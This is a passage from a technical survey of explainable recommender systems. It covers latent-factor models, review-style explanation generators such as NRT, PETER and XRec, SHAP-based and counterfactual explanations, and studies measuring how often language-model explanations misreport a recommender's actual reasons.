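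An explanation can name the feature that contributed least to a predicted rating, even when every number behind the explanation came from the model. According to *Robust Explainable Recommendation* (2024), the model takes the features that the user cares about most and selects the one on which the item scores best. For example, if a customer's attention scores are 5 for aroma, 4 for taste and 3 for price, and a beer's quality scores are 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4, the model would select price. But if the recommender multiplies attention by quality and adds up the results, price contributes only 13.2, compared with 16.8 for taste and 20 for aroma.

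Named features also don't account for the whole recommendation. The 2014 model uses hidden features alongside the explicit ones, much like McAuley and Leskovec's extra factors. In a later model by Chen and colleagues, the final score is a weighted average of a feature score and an ordinary predicted rating, and only the feature score uses named features. Some models predict the rating separately from the features. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) leaves one of these, MTER, out of its test of how well explanations match the model, because MTER doesn't predict ratings directly from the features.

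Scores based on extracted opinions can also mislead customers, even when reported accurately. Chen and colleagues score an item's quality on a feature by counting praise as 1 and complaints as −1, then converting the sum s to 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A beer with four favourable mentions of its taste and one complaint has a sum of 3 and a score of 0.95. A beer with 60 favourable mentions and 50 complaints has a sum of 10 and a score above 0.999, although almost half of the comments on its taste were negative.

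Chen and colleagues mainly criticize the earlier model for giving each user a single set of interests for all products. Someone might care about pixels when buying a camera and style when buying clothes. They listed the ten features that reviewers mentioned most in each of six Yelp categories, and only three features appeared in more than three of the lists. Their own model estimates a user's interest in a feature separately for each item, which should keep it from recommending an item for a feature that is irrelevant to that item.

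### Ratings as averages of user types

Bounded simplex-structured matrix factorization (BSSMF) does away with negative factors altogether. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, approximate the table of ratings X, with a row for each item and a column for each user, as

X ≈ WH.

Each column of W represents an imaginary user, or user type, with a rating for every item. These ratings must stay on the site's scale, say from 1 to 5. Each column of H describes a real user as a mixture of the types, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. A predicted rating is therefore a weighted average of the types' ratings.

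For example, a film fan might be 60% type A, 30% type B and 10% type C. If the types rate a film 4.5, 4.0 and 2.0, the predicted rating is 2.7 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 4.1. The prediction can't exceed 5, it has no bias terms that an explanation could leave out, and two negatives can't multiply to a positive. Raising all three types' ratings of a film by 0.3 raises every user's prediction for that film by 0.3, and anyone who looks at the types can see why.

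Every contribution is positive, but not every type is a reason to watch the film. Type C contributes 0.2, yet the other two types alone would average 4.33, so its low rating pulls the prediction down. To find out whether a type counts for or against a film, we have to compare its rating with the others. The prediction also still reflects the film's general popularity. If all three types rate a film 4.5, everyone's prediction is 4.5, and describing the user's mixture of types doesn't explain it.

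These constraints need not make predictions worse. Vu Thanh and colleagues tested BSSMF on a million MovieLens film ratings and measured the root mean squared error. With five types, BSSMF and an unconstrained factorization both had an error of 0.87. With 100 types, BSSMF's error was 0.89 and the unconstrained model's was 0.99. This comparison favours BSSMF because the unconstrained model had no biases and no penalty on large factors. Vu Thanh and colleagues also proved that under certain conditions only one set of types fits the data, but the proof doesn't cover tables with missing ratings, which recommenders nearly always have.

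Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, used BSSMF to recommend films and explain the recommendations. They trained it on 3.9 million ratings of 100 films, with these results:

| User types | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Adding more types improved the fit to the training ratings but made predictions of new ratings less accurate. Manderlier and colleagues compromised on five types, which were more varied than a set of three but gave slightly less accurate predictions.

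The types had no names, so a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, described them. For each type, it received the films in order of predicted rating, with their titles, scores and genres. Its instructions were to write at most 100 words, make the types clearly different from one another, and not claim that a type liked a film with a score below 4. It named the five types the Epic Enthusiast, the Thought Provoker, the Nostalgic Visionary, the Thrill Seeker and the Dark Explorer.

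These descriptions add much that isn't in the numbers. The Nostalgic Visionary supposedly values "strong narratives and memorable visuals", but BSSMF has no information about narratives or visuals. The language model inferred this taste from a list that included *Aladdin* and *Twelve Monkeys*, which have little obvious in common. It had to produce a theme even if there wasn't one, and the instruction to make the types distinct could have led it to exaggerate their differences. Even so, the Thought Provoker and the Dark Explorer both like dark, intellectually demanding films. Manderlier and colleagues chose this language model partly because its descriptions were well-defined, coherent and distinctive, but a wrong description could have all three qualities. A more informative test would be to give people only the descriptions and see whether they could predict which films each type rates highly.

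The language model also wrote the explanations of individual recommendations, which 326 people later judged. Its instructions included the fact that a film's score is a weighted average over user types, but it had to leave out the weightings and "spark curiosity and interest". In one explanation, it recommended *Jurassic Park* for "its mix of epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition". A customer can't tell from this which user types favoured the film, or by how much.

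Even a complete account of the predicted rating would not fully explain why a person saw one film rather than another, because the choice was partly random. To make the recommendations more varied, Manderlier and colleagues drew three films at random from up to 20 with predicted ratings of at least 4, favoring those with higher ratings. This raised the number of different films recommended from 56 to 95 out of 100. A faithful explanation would have to mention the draw, as in "we expected you to like about 20 films, and this one came up".

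## Recommenders that write explanations in the style of reviews

HFT gives a shop lists of words, and the models with named features give it a template to fill in. In 2017, researchers began training recommenders to write the sentences themselves. In *Neural Rating Regression with Abstractive Tips Generation for Recommendation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier recommenders could only pull words or phrases out of reviews. They wanted a recommender to write short remarks like the tips on Yelp's mobile app, such as "The risotto was excellent. Amazing service." Their program, NRT, imitates how a customer would write a tip, "just as if they have bought and consumed the item".

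NRT and most of its successors learn to predict what a customer would write about an item, and a shop that uses them displays this prediction as the reason for the recommendation. If our beer shop used NRT, a customer who has never bought or tasted the porter might see "great roasted flavour, will buy again" next to it, written as if they had said it themselves.

### Two outputs from the same vectors

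Like HFT, NRT has a list of latent factors for each user and each item. NRT's lists are much longer, with 300 numbers each. Papers on text generation usually call such lists vectors or embeddings. NRT passes the user's vector and the item's vector to two neural networks.

The first network predicts the rating using several layers instead of a dot product. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and maps the results into the range from 0 to 1. A final weighted sum gives the rating. The second network, the decoder, writes the text one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, based on the two vectors and the words written so far. NRT keeps the four most probable unfinished sentences at each step and outputs the most probable tip it finds, with at most 20 words.

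Training adjusts the vectors and both networks together to minimise a single quantity. Leaving out some details, each review adds this amount to it:

λᵣ(r̂ᵤᵢ − rᵤᵢ)² − λₛ Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, u, i)

Here r̂ᵤᵢ is the predicted rating, rᵤᵢ is the rating user u gave item i, and wₜ is the t-th word of the text the user wrote. p is the probability the decoder assigns to that word, given the words before it. The weights λᵣ and λₛ set how much the ratings and the words count.

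HFT's objective also combines squared rating errors with the log-likelihood of reviews, but HFT ignores word order. NRT's decoder learns to write sentences by predicting each word from the ones before it. NRT's full objective adds a penalty on large parameter values and a term for predicting which words appear in the customer's longer review.

Learning from text and ratings together slightly improved NRT's rating predictions. On three Amazon categories and Yelp, its root mean squared error was 0.6% to 2% lower than that of the best of seven other recommenders.

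### From recurrent networks to large language models

NRT's decoder is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the sentence from one word to the next. Att2Seq, another recurrent system from 2017, was designed to generate product reviews from attributes such as the user and the product. Later researchers treated those reviews as explanations.

Li, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation*, switched to a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which relates each word directly to all the earlier ones. When they fed it the user and item identifiers as if they were words, it generated almost the same sentence for everyone. Each identifier appears in the data much less often than an ordinary word, so the network learned to ignore the identifiers. The researchers therefore also trained their system, PETER, to use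 the identifiers to predict which words the explanation will contain, in no particular order. This made the sentences more varied, although on TripAdvisor hotel reviews only 8% were distinct.

PEPLER, which the same three researchers published in 2023, uses GPT-2, a language model already trained on other text. PEPLER puts the user's and the item's vectors into GPT-2's prompt and trains the model further on reviews.

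*XRec* (Ma, Ren and Huang, 2024) uses a larger language model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and leaves it unchanged. A separate recommender, LightGCN, first learns a vector for each user and item from records of which users chose which items. It repeatedly mixes each user's vector with those of the items they chose, and each item's vector with those of its users, so people with overlapping histories end up with similar vectors. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's choices from those of such similar people.

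A small adapter then converts these vectors into a form the language model can process. XRec inserts the converted vectors at reserved places in the prompt and again in every layer of the model. The prompt also contains the item's name, short written profiles, and a question about why the user would interact with the item. Training changes only the adapter and uses only the text part of the formula above as its objective.

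Mishra, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"*, tested whether LightGCN's vectors matter by replacing them with one fixed random pair for all users and items and retraining the adapter. A language model scored how closely the explanations matched the target texts, and the average score on Amazon books fell from 67 to 57. The test of the altered version used only 300 examples and the scores varied widely, but the drop suggests that XRec's text depends on the user and the item.

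An explanation can depend on a customer's vector without reporting how a recommender used that vector. The recommender may even be a separate program from the one that writes the explanation, since Ma and colleagues designed XRec to work with any recommender. Mishra and colleagues consider this independence XRec's biggest limitation. They expect it to cause the most trouble with unusual recommendations, because customers would most want those explained and XRec may have no information about what led to them.

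*Reasoning-guided Collaborative Filtering with Language Models for Explainable Recommendation* (2026) describes a system in which one language model produces both the recommendation and the explanation in a single step, without a separate recommender. The system also scores reasoning texts for coherence, completeness, relevance and consistency, and keeps the best. But a text could score well on all four and still not give the actual reason for the recommendation.

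### What the training rewards

In the earlier example, the customer's predicted rating for the porter was 4.8. Her dislike of pale ales contributed 0.9 of this, and the dark-beer factor contributed 0.3. Suppose a program with a decoder makes the same prediction for the same reasons. She then buys the porter, gives it five stars and writes "lovely roasted flavour".

The rating part of the objective is (4.8 − 5)² = 0.04, which doesn't depend on the words. For the text part, suppose the decoder gave "lovely" a probability of 0.1, "roasted" 0.2 and "flavour" 0.5. Their product is 0.01, so the text part is −log 0.01 = 4.61. If training raises the probability of "roasted" to 0.4, the text part falls to 3.91. The sentence "you tend to dislike pale ales, and this isn't one" would be a more faithful explanation, but she didn't write it, so training makes it less probable.

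Another version of the program might also predict 4.8, but only because the porter is popular with everyone. If its decoder gives the same probabilities, both parts of the objective have the same values as before. Training therefore doesn't favor a program whose text matches its calculation over one whose text doesn't.

NRT's two networks share the user's and the item's vectors, which probably connects the rating and the text to some extent, because a person's tastes affect both ratings and reviews. In HFT, a single number enters the rating and sets a topic's share, whereas each network in NRT learns its own weights for the 300 numbers in each vector. The rating could therefore depend mostly on some of those numbers and the text mostly on others.

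An experiment by Li, Zhang and Chen supports this. They trained PETER on the TripAdvisor data without the rating part of its objective. Its predicted ratings became useless, with an average error of 3.10 stars instead of 0.63, but its text was as good as before. BLEU-4, which measures overlap with the reviewer's sentence in runs of up to four words, rose slightly from 1.11 to 1.15. The text also named the feature that the reviewer had mentioned just as often, in about 7% of cases. The ordinary PETER's text might still be related to its ratings, but a good score for the text doesn't show that it is.

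NRT links the predicted rating to the tip more directly, by rounding the rating to a whole number and passing it to the decoder. Li, Wang and colleagues intended this to control the tip's sentiment. In one of their examples, a predicted rating of 2.25 came with the tip "Not as good as i expected." The tone fits the prediction, but the tip doesn't explain why the prediction was low.

Most later systems don't pass the rating on in this way. Sani and colleagues found that the tone of these systems' text often didn't match the predicted rating, even for CIER, whose designers had tried to align the two.

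### A customer's opinion in place of the system's reason

This is part of Sani and colleagues' broader objection that review-style explanations confuse a customer's opinion with the system's reasoning. A review is one person's account of an experience, often an emotional one, written afterwards.

Because they imitate reviews, some of their sample outputs express personal opinions. For a film on Amazon, PETER produced "i 'm not a big fan of mel gibson" and then broke off partway through the next clause. The "i" refers to neither the recommender, which has no opinion of Gibson, nor the customer, who hasn't said anything. For a business on Yelp, one version of PEPLER wrote, as if it were a customer, that it would probably not be back.

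Other outputs are harmless but would suit almost any customer. One hotel guest had written about taking the boat into town to shop and see the sights. For this guest, PETER and one version of PEPLER both produced "the pool is nice". Training encourages such sentences because, when the vectors don't show what a particular guest will mention, the most probable text is something many guests write. PETER also always picks the most probable next word. In the TripAdvisor data, 98% of the reviewers' own sentences are distinct, compared with 8% of PETER's.

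A predicted review could still be useful if the shop presented it as a predicted review. For example, the shop could write, "Customers with tastes like yours often praise the roasted flavour." If that were true, our customer would learn something about the porter, and the shop wouldn't be claiming to describe the program's calculation.

Ma and colleagues had also worried that reviews are subjective and don't always state the writer's reasons, so they had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, turn each review into an explicit explanation and trained XRec on these explanations. In their example, a Yelp user describes a date night with slow service at first, great drinks and amazing food. The resulting explanation is that the user would enjoy the business for its delicious food, great drinks and cosy atmosphere.

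This reads more like an explanation than PETER's sentences do, but it adds a cosy atmosphere that the review doesn't mention and leaves out the slow service. GPT-3.5 Turbo received only the review and instructions to explain why the user would enjoy the business, so it had no information about any recommender. So XRec learns to imitate a language model's favourable summary of a customer's opinion.

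### Checking the text against the customer's own review

These texts are mostly wrong even as predictions of what a customer will say. Kabongo and Guigue collected about 1.1 million Amazon reviews in five categories: toys, clothes, beauty, sports and mobile phones. They used the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 to split each review into short statements about the product. The model labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral and assigned it one of ten topics for that product category.

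In one example, a customer reviews a sweater bought as a gift. The customer writes that the material feels cheap, the sweater runs true to size and the design is cute, and adds that they have shopped with the brand for years. The language model keeps the three statements about the sweater and drops the rest. Fixed rules then combine the three into a reference explanation that the user would appreciate the cute design, may dislike the cheap material and seems indifferent to the sizing.

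Kabongo and Guigue trained six systems on these explanations: Att2Seq, NRT, PETER, PEPLER, XRec and CER, a version of PETER that tries to align its text with the rating. They split each generated explanation into statements and had a language model judge each one against the reference. Precision is the average of these judgements:

precision = (1/n) Σₖ f(sₖ, e)

Here n is the number of generated statements, sₖ is one of them, e is the reference explanation, and f is the judge's score for how well e supports sₖ.

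Suppose a system writes that the sweater has a cute design, soft material, a warm lining and bright colours. If the judge gives 1 for a supported statement and 0 for any other, only the cute design counts, and precision is 1/4, or 25%. Recall measures how much of the reference the system covered. The system mentioned one of the three statements in the reference, so recall is 33%.

The actual results were about as poor as in this invented example. This table shows the average precision in per cent:

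| System | Toys | Clothes | Beauty | Sports | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4 | 21 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Att2Seq | 23 | 27 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| PETER | 18 | 24 | 23 | 24 | 22 |
| CER | 19 | 22 | 23 | 23 | 26 |
| PEPLER | 16 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 21 |
| XRec | 23 | 30 | 28 | 33 | 32 |

Recall was usually even lower than precision and never exceeded 30%. Att2Seq, one of the two oldest systems, had higher precision than PETER, CER and PEPLER in every category. XRec, which uses a far larger language model, beat Att2Seq by at most seven percentage points and was slightly worse on toys.

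The same explanations had the high BERTScores mentioned earlier. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, so it mainly rewards similar vocabulary. Sani and colleagues found a BERTScore of 0.94 between "I loved the spacious rooms and the beautiful city view" and the scrambled sentence "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I". In Kabongo and Guigue's data, the fixed rules also give all the reference explanations much the same wording around the statements. A system can learn this wording without learning anything about the sweater, which probably raises the similarity scores further. XRec had some of the lowest similarity scores, despite having the highest precision in four categories.

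Kabongo and Guigue also used a second type of judge, a model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It compared individual statements and gave precision between 4.66% and 24.80%, but it ranked the systems differently from the first judge. XRec now had the lowest precision in four of the five categories, and in four categories its statements contradicted the reference more strongly than they agreed with it. NRT had the highest precision, 24.80% on phones, but its recall there was under 4%. A system can get high precision by making only a few statements that apply to many products. These results are therefore weak evidence about which system is best, but both judges gave all six low precision.

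Precision understates accuracy because a statement can be true without appearing in the review. The sweater may well have a warm lining that the reviewer didn't mention. Many statements are also opinions, and another customer might find the material good. Another real customer's review of the sweater would probably also score well below 100%, so comparing the systems with such reviews would show how much of the shortfall comes from the systems themselves. The language models that extract and judge the statements can also make mistakes.

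Checking an explanation against facts about the item avoids some of these problems. *HELM* did this with explanations of recommendations by GPT-4, now an old model, and found factual errors in 18.3% of them. Experts still rated GPT-4's explanations 4.02 out of 5 for faithfulness on average. Template sentences were accurate 97.1% of the time, but the experts rated them only 3.78. *HELM* attributes the templates' lower perceived quality to their generic, impersonal content.

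None of these checks measures faithfulness to the recommender's calculation. If the shop told our customer that she would love the porter's roasted flavour, and her review later praised it, precision would be 100%, even though most of the match between her and the porter came from her dislike of pale ales. If the shop recommended a beer for its popularity, the faithful explanation "other customers rate this well above average" would probably have a precision of zero, because people rarely mention the average rating in their reviews.

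### True features that the customer doesn't care about

Kabongo and Guigue's precision measure depends on both whether a statement is true of the item and whether the user cares about it. Wang and Liu separate the two by comparing the features an explanation mentions with the item's actual attributes and, separately, with the features the user has liked in the past.

An explanation contains a factual hallucination if it mentions a feature that the item doesn't have. Crediting Steven Spielberg with a film that Christopher Nolan directed is one of their examples. An explanation is preference-inconsistent if it offers a feature as a reason although the user has never praised it and probably wouldn't like it. In symbols, this is a feature f for which

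f ∉ Fᵤ and gᵤ(f) < τ,

where Fᵤ is the set of features that user u has liked, gᵤ(f) is how much the user would like f, and τ is a threshold. Praising a film's visual effects to someone who watches films for the plot is preference-inconsistent even if the effects are stunning.

No one can observe gᵤ directly, so Wang and Liu estimate it. They convert every feature into a vector that represents its meaning and average the vectors of the features the user has praised in reviews. A new feature counts as acceptable if the cosine similarity between its vector and this average is at least 0.4. This allows for new interests, as long as they resemble old ones.

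Wang and Liu argue that explanations that are inconsistent with a user's preferences result mainly from the evidence given to the language model. A system that looks up facts about a film tends to find popular, general ones, and the language model then bases its explanation on them. Their system, PURE, chooses the evidence before the model starts writing. It looks for paths from items in the user's history to the recommended item in a knowledge graph, a network of facts that connects items through attributes such as author and genre.

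PURE scores each path by how well it fits the user's interests and how specific its facts are. Entities linked to many others score low. It then picks five paths that differ from one another and gives them to the language model as text and as vectors.

Wang and Liu compared PURE with six other systems, all using the same eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One of them, G-Refer, also retrieves evidence from a graph but doesn't select it by preference in this way. The table gives the average percentage of features in an explanation that were factually wrong, followed by the percentage that were preference-inconsistent:

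| System | Books | Films and TV | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEPLER | 41.1 / 55.5 | 35.5 / 49.5 | 52.6 / 46.7 |
| G-Refer | 11.2 / 45.5 | 9.5 / 31.5 | 18.6 / 55.2 |
| PURE | 9.8 / 16.8 | 8.2 / 14.5 | 7.3 / 12.1 |

G-Refer's results show that the two problems are separate. On books, its explanations were nearly as accurate as PURE's, yet almost half of the features they mentioned didn't suit the user. When Wang and Liu ran PURE without selecting among the paths, the share of wrong features on books rose only from 9.8% to 11.5%, but the share of preference-inconsistent ones rose from 16.8% to 38.5%. PURE's recommendations were slightly less accurate than the best system's. On books, PURE put the right item in its top five 55.2% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the best system.

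In one example, a reader who liked *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* gets a recommendation for *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine*. G-Refer's explanation was about the stress of modern office life. PURE's described a socially awkward woman who slowly opens up to others, and compared the book's focus on inner growth with that of the two books the reader already liked.

The measure of preference inconsistency favours PURE to some extent, because both the measure and PURE's selection of paths reward similarity to the user's history. However, they calculate this similarity differently, and PURE wasn't trained on the measure. Wang and Liu also asked 15 graduate students to compare explanations by PURE and G-Refer for 450 user-item pairs. The students saw a summary of each user's past reviews and chose the explanation that fitted it better. Their majority choice agreed with the measure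 in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the dataset. The measure therefore seems to reflect what outsiders consider a suitable reason for a given user, although the users themselves didn't take part.

Wang and Liu describe agreement with a user's preferences as part of faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it is closer to plausibility, because it is measured without examining how the recommender reached its decision. The measure could even penalise a faithful explanation, such as "You tend to dislike pale ales, and this isn't one." The porter isn't a pale ale and our customer has never praised one, so a program that only lists the features in the sentence could count "pale ale" as both a factual hallucination and a preference inconsistency.

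## Explanations written from measured influences on a recommendation

Recommenders that imitate reviews learn what customers write, but nothing in their training ties the words to the reasons for a rating. Some researchers therefore first measure which inputs influenced the recommendation, and then have a language model put the result into a sentence. The language model should not have to infer the reasons itself, but the explanation can still be wrong if the measurement picks out the wrong inputs or the sentence misstates a correct measurement.

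### A recommender with readable inputs

Measuring influence doesn't help a customer who can't understand the inputs. We might find that the 17th number in her NRT vector raised her predicted rating by 0.3, which would be accurate but meaningless to her. Sani and colleagues therefore built their system, FIRE, around a new recommender whose inputs all have names. FIRE explains only this recommender's predictions, so a shop with a different recommender would have to replace it to use FIRE.

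For each hotel, film or restaurant review in the training data, the language model GPT-4.1 mini inferred a customer need and the item feature that met or failed to meet it. For example, it extracted a desire for choice when dining and the feature "diverse food offerings" from a hotel review that praised the hot and cold dishes. A clustering program then grouped phrases with similar meanings, keeping needs and features separate. The language model named each group based on the five phrases nearest its centre.

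The recommender takes two numbers for each group, a count of the reviews that mention it and the sum of their ratings. If three of a guest's reviews mention cleanliness, with ratings of 5, 4 and 2, the numbers are 3 and 11. The recommender is XGBoost, which builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It predicts whether a customer's opinion of an item will be positive (3.5 stars or more), negative (2.5 or less) or neutral.

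A method called SHAP then measures how much each input contributed to the prediction, using Shapley values from game theory. Suppose the chance of a positive opinion is 50% for an average guest and hotel. The hotel's gym alone would raise it to 60%, the guest's interest in exercise alone would leave it at 50%, and both together would raise it to 80%. If we add the gym first, the gym accounts for 10 points and the interest for 20. If we add the interest first, the interest accounts for 0 points and the gym for 30. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so the gym gets 20 points and the interest 10, which add up to the full 30-point rise. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so SHAP often estimates the averages from a sample.

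FIRE selects the inputs with the largest absolute SHAP values and passes up to five of their names to the language model, along with the predicted opinion. The language model must explain in at most 20 to 30 words how a feature meets or fails a need.

The prompt doesn't include the SHAP values, so the language model has no information about which of the five inputs mattered most or which counted against the item. For example, a hotel's location might lower the chance of a positive opinion by 15 points but be outweighed by other features. Location could still be among the five names, and for a positive prediction the prompt calls for an enthusiastic account of why the hotel is a great match. The language model could then easily praise the location, unless the group's name is itself unfavourable.

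The language model also has to supply the connection between need and feature. One explanation for a hotel guest included the phrase "spacious bathrooms that enhance your comfort and connectivity needs". Bathrooms and connectivity may both have influenced the prediction, but that doesn't mean one mattered because of the other. Sani and colleagues count such sentences as failures, along with explanations that mention no feature of the item because all the influential inputs described the user. The latter may be more faithful, since adding a hotel feature would misreport a prediction that depended mainly on the guest.

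### What FIRE's results show

Giving the recommender readable inputs didn't make it less accurate than its competitors. This table shows weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for the three kinds of opinion and weights each kind by how common it is. The last row is the estimated score for always predicting a positive opinion, based on the mix of ratings in each dataset.

| | TripAdvisor | Amazon | Yelp |
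|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Best of six other systems | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Always "positive" | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The Amazon result is the most convincing. On TripAdvisor, where most ratings are high, no system did much better than a program that ignores its inputs.

Sani and colleagues checked whether each explanation mentioned the need and the feature that a language model had found in the customer's review. FIRE's explanations matched the need in 50% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the feature in 24% to 50%. The strongest competitor was PRAG, which writes explanations from sentences retrieved from past reviews. It matched 46% to 50% of needs and 22% to 36% of features, and did slightly better than FIRE on features in the Yelp data. The other systems matched at most 37% of needs and 20% of features. Between 91% and 99% of FIRE's sentences were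 distinct.

Scoring explanations against guests' reviews is an odd test for researchers who object to treating reviews as explanations. A sentence that correctly named the inputs with the largest SHAP values would score zero if the guest then wrote about something else. Eighteen people also rated how well the language model extracted features and scored explanations, with averages between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5, but they didn't compare the explanations with the SHAP values. The argument that FIRE's explanations are faithful therefore depends on its design, which leaves the language model a lot to fill in.

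### Errors between the measurement and the text

Other researchers have measured how often language models misreport SHAP values, though for predictions about people instead of products. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained programs to make predictions about loan applicants, employees, students and law school applicants. They chose 400 people with unfavourable predictions. Five language models received the three most influential features for each person, including the SHAP values and their signs, and wrote an explanation. The table shows how often the text gave the right direction of influence and the right order of importance, in per cent:

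| Language model | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2 | 72.5 |

In 86% of the errors about direction, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these plausible falsehoods. In the employee data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. When all three features favoured a student, some models invented a problem, describing students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past". The two smallest models presented more than half of the favourable features as reasons against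 the person, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An earlier experiment shows that language models can write the expected explanation even when the data contradict it. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, reversed the signs in SHAP tables before giving them to four language models, all now old. A reversed table might imply that scoring more goals lowered a football team's chance of winning an award. The models still wrote the original, sensible direction in 15% to 31% of cases. Real recommenders can also rely on odd patterns, which a developer looking for faults would particularly want to see.

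Checking the text against the measurement removes most of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had a language model extract the direction, order and values from each draft. A simple program compared these with the SHAP table, and the language model revised the draft wherever they differed. Of 100 drafts, 31 initially contained errors, partly because He and Martens had chosen the worst of four sets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three still had reported errors at the end.

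They then had the language model suggest ways to make the text flow better. This left errors in 25 or 28 of the texts, depending on the version, and made the order of importance less accurate than in the first drafts. Some suggestions moved similar features next to each other and others reversed an influence to fit common sense, edits that make an explanation more plausible but less faithful.

### Removing films until the recommendation changes

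SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs, while a counterfactual explanation gives a set of changes to the input that would have changed the decision. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual explanations to a neural network that recommends films based on a list of those a person has watched. Because films already have names, the researchers didn't have to rebuild the recommender as Sani and colleagues did.

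They looked for past films whose removal would push the top recommendation out of the top five. If H is the person's history, i* the top recommendation and C the set of removed films, then C must satisfy

i* ∉ Top₅(H \ C),

where H \ C is the history without the films in C. For example, if the recommender puts *Jurassic Park* first for someone who has watched 100 films, C might contain 12 of them. With the other 88 as input, *Jurassic Park* would rank sixth or lower.

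Cahlik and colleagues tried seven existing methods of finding such sets on MovieLens data, and counted an attempt as a failure if it needed to remove more than 50 films. ACCENT, which estimates how strongly each past interaction influenced the recommendation, found the smallest sets, averaging 10.4 films, and succeeded 99% of the time. Removal guided by SHAP did worst, with the largest sets, averaging 20.8 films, and a success rate of 76%. Sets of one or two films, which are short enough for a shop to list, made up at most 7% of the successes.

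Several different sets may displace the same recommendation, so the choice of method affects the explanation. In *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, Hasami and Mansoury (2025) found that item popularity can skew ACCENT's sets, and they explored using language models to bring the sets closer to users' tastes. This adjustment could improve an explanation if ACCENT causes the skew, but if the recommender itself relies too much on popular films, the adjustment would hide that reliance.

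### Summarising the removed films

Few people would read a list of 10 to 21 films, so Cahlik and colleagues had a language model summarise it in a phrase that follows "because you watched". They gave the model only the genres and years of up to 20 films drawn at random from the removed set and up to 20 from the rest of the history, to keep it from using information about particular titles from its training.

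They defined two measures of how well an explanation T describes the removed films:

correctness = share of removed films that match T

informativeness = correctness − share of remaining films that match T

Both measures use samples of up to 20 films. The second is necessary because the explanation "films" would match every removed film and explain nothing. A classifier trained on human judgements predicted whether a film matched an explanation, with 92% accuracy on test cases. Another classifier assessed the quality of the language.

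Cahlik and colleagues tested three small language models with each of the seven removal methods. They also trained each model further to prefer explanations that a language-model judge had scored highly. Average correctness ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 and average informativeness from 0.07 to 0.22. Linguistic quality ranged from 0.59 to 0.91 and was mostly above 0.7. So the explanations read well, but on average they matched only about 39% of the films they summarised, along with about 25% of the viewer's other films.

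The model Ministral 8B reached the highest correctness score, 0.52, after the extra training, up from 0.32. Its informativeness rose only from 0.11 to 0.13. The training had mainly made its explanations broader, since they now matched 39% of the remaining films, up from 21% (correctness minus informativeness).

One explanation was that the viewer had watched "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s". It got full marks for language, but its correctness was 0.25 and its informativeness −0.20. This means it matched 25% of the sampled films whose removal displaced the recommendation, but 45% of those sampled from the rest of the viewer's history. The explanation would probably still have seemed right to the viewer, who had watched plenty of comedies from those decades.

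Another explanation, "drama films from 1960s to 1990s", had the highest informativeness of the five published examples, at 0.40. It matched half of the removed films and only a tenth of the others, but it scored zero for language. A developer who chose between these two explanations by how well they read would pick the less informative one.

Some of the inaccuracy may come from the limited information given to the language model. A recommender trained on viewing histories can link films because the same people watch them, even when their genres and years differ. A description based only on genre and decade could not explain that link.

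### Two ways to measure a cause

Cahlik and colleagues criticise FIRE for relying on "correlational importance rather than causal interventions". This criticism is too strong, because SHAP also compares the model's output with and without an input. A better objection is that SHAP usually explains a score rather than the decision the customer wants to know about.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, illustrate this with three inputs that are each 0 or 1. The system acts if its score is at least 1, and the score is

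A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃.

When all three inputs are 1, the score is 22. The decision changes only when A₁ and A₂ are both set to 0. Setting A₃ to 0 lowers the score to 2, but the system still acts. Yet A₃ has the largest Shapley value, 10 compared with 6 each for A₁ and A₂, which makes it seem most important.

We could apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The 0 correctly reflects that A₃ made no difference. However, a system with the score A₁A₂ has the same three values, and in that system setting either A₁ or A₂ to 0 would be enough to change the decision. A customer therefore can't tell from these values whether one thing would have to change or two, but can tell from a counterfactual explanation.

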